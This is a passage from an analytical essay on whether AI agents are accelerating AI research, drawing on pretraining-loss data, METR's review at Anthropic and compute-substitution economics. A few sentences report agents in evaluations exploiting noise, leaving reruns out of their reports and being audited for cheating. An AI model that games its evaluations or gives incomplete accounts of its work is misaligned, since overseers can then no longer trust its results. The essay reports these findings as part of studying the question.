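The causes are partly different, though. Blind search relied on small tests because it needed so many of them. The shadow agents rejected promising ideas based on small datasets, with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. More resources would not have helped unless the agents had also recognized that their evidence was too weak. An evolutionary search favours lucky candidates because its selection rule doesn't separate luck from quality. The agents in InnovationEval knew the difference, and they exploited noise using the same understanding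 of it that let the speedrun agents make finer comparisons.

Other failures, such as misreading a broken experiment as a discovery, drifting from instructions or leaving the reruns out of a report, have no counterpart in blind search. Random mutation doesn't interpret experiments, follow instructions or write reports. People who used evolutionary search had to inspect the winning program, and people who use research agents also have to check the agent's account of how it found the program. Owen and Bye point out that this checking reduces the value of the agents' work.

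Outside checks can prevent some of this. Jaffe and Sherburn audited every run in TasteVal and found no cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. They had worded the instructions to discourage cheating, kept the final test hidden and used other models to review each experiment and report. Poor judgment may be harder to fix from outside. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that later led to rejection while the agents still had days left to start again.

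## Progress inside AI companies and the limit set by compute

In published tests, agents get a tiny fraction of the computing that goes into a frontier model. If AI already speeds up research at full scale, the best evidence should be in the AI companies' own records. OpenAI and Anthropic opened more of these in late 2026 than they had before. Judging by the record of blind search, one would expect them to show only a few useful finds and a pace of progress that still depended on chips and human staff.

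### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In the accompanying post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposed this loss as a common measure for AI companies.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives a probability for the fourth. The loss is the average, over all N tokens in the sample, of the negative logarithm of the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the correct token:

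L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

OpenAI calls this log-perplexity. A loss of L means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about e⁻ᴸ. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to probabilities of 37% and 40%. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76 (a probability of 47%), began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

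Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Computing that grows at a steady rate wouldn't produce this acceleration. In the usual scaling laws, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing than the last, so the curve should flatten.

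Progress along the slow early line was uneven, however. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, more than three years' progress at 0.022 a year. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 then differed little from GPT-4, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. So part of the recent fall only returned OpenAI to a level it had already reached with a larger model.

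### Two years of research arriving at once

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks that mostly public information explains the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By many accounts, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use chips that it previously couldn't use well. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, and gw puts the interval between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 at five or six months, so there was time for another large run.

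On this account, human researchers did ordinary work and the results arrived late. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and thinks METR should have included it. That seems right, because this account explains the timing of the bend more easily than a gradual improvement in AI assistance does.

If OpenAI has mainly been working through a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly in 2027, once the company has caught up. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast decline should continue. Plotting the loss against training compute, as Raschka would like, could show sooner how much of the fall came from larger runs, but not whether people or agents found the improvements in method.

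There are also doubts about the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. A larger vocabulary usually packs more text into each token, which makes each one harder to guess. An uncorrected change would make progress around 2024 look too slow, but it wouldn't produce a steep fall in 2026. Using code as the test material could produce one. Raschka lists the share of code in the training mix among the unglamorous things that pretraining teams adjust, and a larger share would lower the loss on code without making the model better at everything else.

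The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Now loss seems to be improving faster than capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note about why OpenAI's loss broke its trend when two broader capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. The sevenfold acceleration in loss has not brought an equal acceleration in what models can do.

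Anthropic responded with its own figures in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows the company's loss over time beside OpenAI's, and both decline. Companies use different tokenizers and data, so the levels aren't comparable. It's also hard to infer AI's contribution from a falling curve, since loss also fell when people did all the research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their problem-solving and coding.

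### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure AI's effect on research took place inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

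METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included.

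METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure. If the 1.9 figure is right, AI would account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

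Outsiders can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

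Anthropic's estimate was similar, although the public version made it sound lower. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

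The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish than the speed-up itself. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 merely repeated one that OpenAI had gone through a year earlier. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, because they weren't good enough then to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a very similar one later.

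This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, since the earlier period then already contains OpenAI's acceleration. METR instead suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. But nostalgebraist's explanation fits late 2025 better than the following summer, and METR attributes much of the earlier change to non-AI factors, so the two disagree mostly about 2026.

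With so few models, the shape of the trend depends on which ones an analyst includes. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways. One version that fitted well had a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before. From this and other versions, dprkay guessed that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had reached twice the old rate only recently. Hiring may also have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them called it the most important factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had redacted.

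Even so, Anthropic's progress does seem to differ from the earlier record, since none of the blind searches came close to speeding up a whole company's research. But the difference could come from agents writing code, finding bugs and setting up experiments faster, rather than from agents discovering better algorithms. AutoML wasn't used for those engineering tasks.

### How OpenAI measures research activity

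OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI expected overall progress to increase by less than these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. It said that people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue.

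OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorted its measures into inputs, process and outputs. METR's evidence falls into much the same categories.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's November report |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training compute, headcount, AI usage | Agent usage, its cost relative to staff, how researchers divide their time |
| Process | Interviews and staff surveys | Research activity, researchers' views on using AI |
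| Outputs | AECI | Lines of code changed, experiments run, a capability index |

Lines of code and numbers of experiments are outputs only in a limited sense, because a company can run three times as many experiments and learn nothing more. The same problem affects a widely noticed figure from September, that OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human one. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this counts how long agents run rather than what they find. An agent that spends eight hours waiting for a training run to finish might add as much to the total as one that solves a problem.

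The success rates in the November report are more useful, and very uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They managed 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models. An agent that watches training runs overnight can save a lot of computing on experiments by catching faults early, even if it never has an original idea.

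Google's published figures don't show how much agents contribute overall to improving Gemini. Alphabet, its parent company, has said that AI generates half of the new code at Google, but that includes code for far more than AI research. Google DeepMind credited AlphaEvolve with cutting Gemini's training time by 1%, but that figure covers only one routine.

None of these companies has published the most direct evidence, which is how much computing it uses per confirmed full-scale improvement and how that amount has changed over time. Anthropic's index comes closest, because it measures finished models. But it combines the effects of better ideas, larger training runs and more staff, and most of the information needed to separate these effects is confidential.

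### Whether research labour can replace compute

Lambert's argument that progress follows computing power would matter less if companies could make up for a shortage of chips with more research labour. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily a producer can replace one input with another. A taxi company can't replace cars with drivers, so its elasticity is close to zero. A farm that can harvest with either machines or workers has a high elasticity. If σ is above 1 in research, adding labour can keep raising output even when the amount of computing stays fixed, but if σ is below 1, fixed computing eventually limits output, however much labour is added.

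A standard formula for research effort E is

E = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r), with r = 1 − 1/σ,

where K is computing for experiments, L is research labour and a is the weight of computing. Suppose that a is 0.2, that K stays at 1, and that AI multiplies the labour. The weight and elasticities here are illustrative.

| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
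| 3 times as much | 2.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 10 times | 7.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 67 times | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | Approaches 5 times |

The columns hardly differ at first. Doubling research effort takes 2.3 times the labour if σ is 2 and 2.7 times if σ is 0.5. A twofold speed-up like the one METR found at Anthropic is therefore compatible with both almost unlimited acceleration and a limit a little above twofold.

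Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He thinks the report counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which more labour barely helps unless computing grows faster too. It doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that computing caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, which counts slightly against an early ceiling, but METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Steady growth in training compute also doesn't show that compute for experiments grew steadily. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, labour accounts for less of the progress.

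Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their estimate put σ at about 2.6, which means labour could readily replace computing, but the other put it close to zero for the same companies, which means extra labour or computing would achieve little without more of the other.

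The versions differ in what counts as a unit of experimental computing. The first counts raw computing, which became much cheaper over the decade relative to researchers' pay. The companies used far more of it per researcher, which suggests that computing can replace researchers' labour, so the estimate is high. The second counts the number of experiments a company could run near the size of the current leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. The companies did not shift from large experiments towards hiring researchers, as would be expected if labour were a good replacement, so the estimate is low.

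Which version is right therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn about a large model from a small experiment. If small runs are informative, raw compute is the right measure, and a clever researcher can learn more from the same number of chips. If only near-frontier runs are informative, everyone's progress is limited by how many of those runs are available. The answer probably varies between types of research. Data from four companies over one decade can't settle the question, especially since staff and compute both grew quickly throughout.

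AI labour also differs from the human labour in those data because it runs on chips. dprkay estimated from OpenAI's September graph that spending on agents had doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 a day for a researcher at the 90th percentile. By November, Udinmwen reported bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers. Those are prices for using the models, and the company's own costs may be much lower. But chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so if a company with a fixed supply of chips keeps adding agents, it will eventually have fewer chips for the experiments those agents need.

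### Gains that appear only at scale

A second difficulty is that some improvements help little on small models. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the source of this gain. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency each had contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. From published work, they estimated that other innovations added less than another factor of 10.

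Most of the missing gain came from improvements that grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes and found that the advantage of transformers grew with the amount of computing used. By extending that trend to larger models, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain overall.

Suppose a new architecture has no advantage over the existing one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles each time compute grows tenfold. With 100,000 times the compute, it is 32 times as efficient as the existing one. Architecture search and AutoML-Zero tested only small models, so they would have rejected such an idea even if they had produced it. An agent that made a single small comparison would have done the same.

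An agent could do better by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its lead grows, which is roughly how Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference. This takes more runs than a single comparison but far fewer chips than training at full scale. It also assumes that the trend will continue, and this assumption can fail in the other direction, as it did when Lion and VeLO fell behind on larger models.

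Small-scale progress has been slower than the usual estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known model recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, from different kinds of evidence, that are all close to three or four times a year. Gains that depend on scale could explain part of the gap, though the measures also differ and companies keep some of their methods secret.

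AutoML searched mainly for architectures, optimizers and settings, which on these figures produced the smaller share of the improvement. Agents can also work on the larger share, which came from data, because they can collect, filter and rewrite training text. But if algorithmic progress depends heavily on building ever larger models, it will slow whenever growth in computing power slows, however many agents are looking for ideas. Davidson regards this as a separate reason for caution, which METR's report hardly addresses.

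### Pretraining and the analogy with mathematics

Pachocki suggested that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, like the one AI had just produced in mathematics. OpenAI's models had quickly gone from being useful assistants to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few people would have predicted that from the record of earlier theorem-proving software.

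According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when its loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the rate since February, or in almost three years at the earlier rate. But forecasting the loss doesn't tell us which abilities will come with it, and a loss of 0.70 could bring great skill at pretraining research or at something else. When the graph appeared, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on it.

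Mathematics is also unusually suited to search. A proof checker can test a finished formal proof quickly and conclusively. A wrong proof wastes little beyond the effort of writing it, so c is small in the cost formula c/p, and thousands of agents can fail without holding up the one that succeeds. By contrast, an idea for pretraining has to be tested in small runs, which may mislead, and then in larger ones, and nobody knows for certain that it works on a frontier model until someone has trained one with it. If the largest runs take three or four months, a company can complete only three or four of them one after another in a year, even if it combines many changes in each.

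Easy checking helps when training models as well as when using them. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but it found no acceleration in an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. Models taking that benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Frontier pretraining is in some ways more extreme, because it allows very few attempts and the results come slowly.

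The contrast weakens the analogy considerably but doesn't destroy it. Checking a proof takes little computing, but finding one can take a great deal, so compute can limit mathematics too. Some parts of pretraining are also easy to check, such as whether a program computes the same result faster. And many valuable improvements show up in small tests. The runs by Patel and Han that showed a twelvefold gain from better data used at most 10¹⁹ operations each, or about seven hours on one H100 chip at 40% of its peak speed. Agents could run an enormous number of experiments that size.

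A rapid series of discoveries is therefore most plausible for data, efficient code and other improvements whose benefits appear early and last at larger sizes. New architectures like the transformer are harder because a seven-hour run may not show their main advantage. Agents might produce promising architectures just as quickly, but testing them would still have to wait for large training runs.
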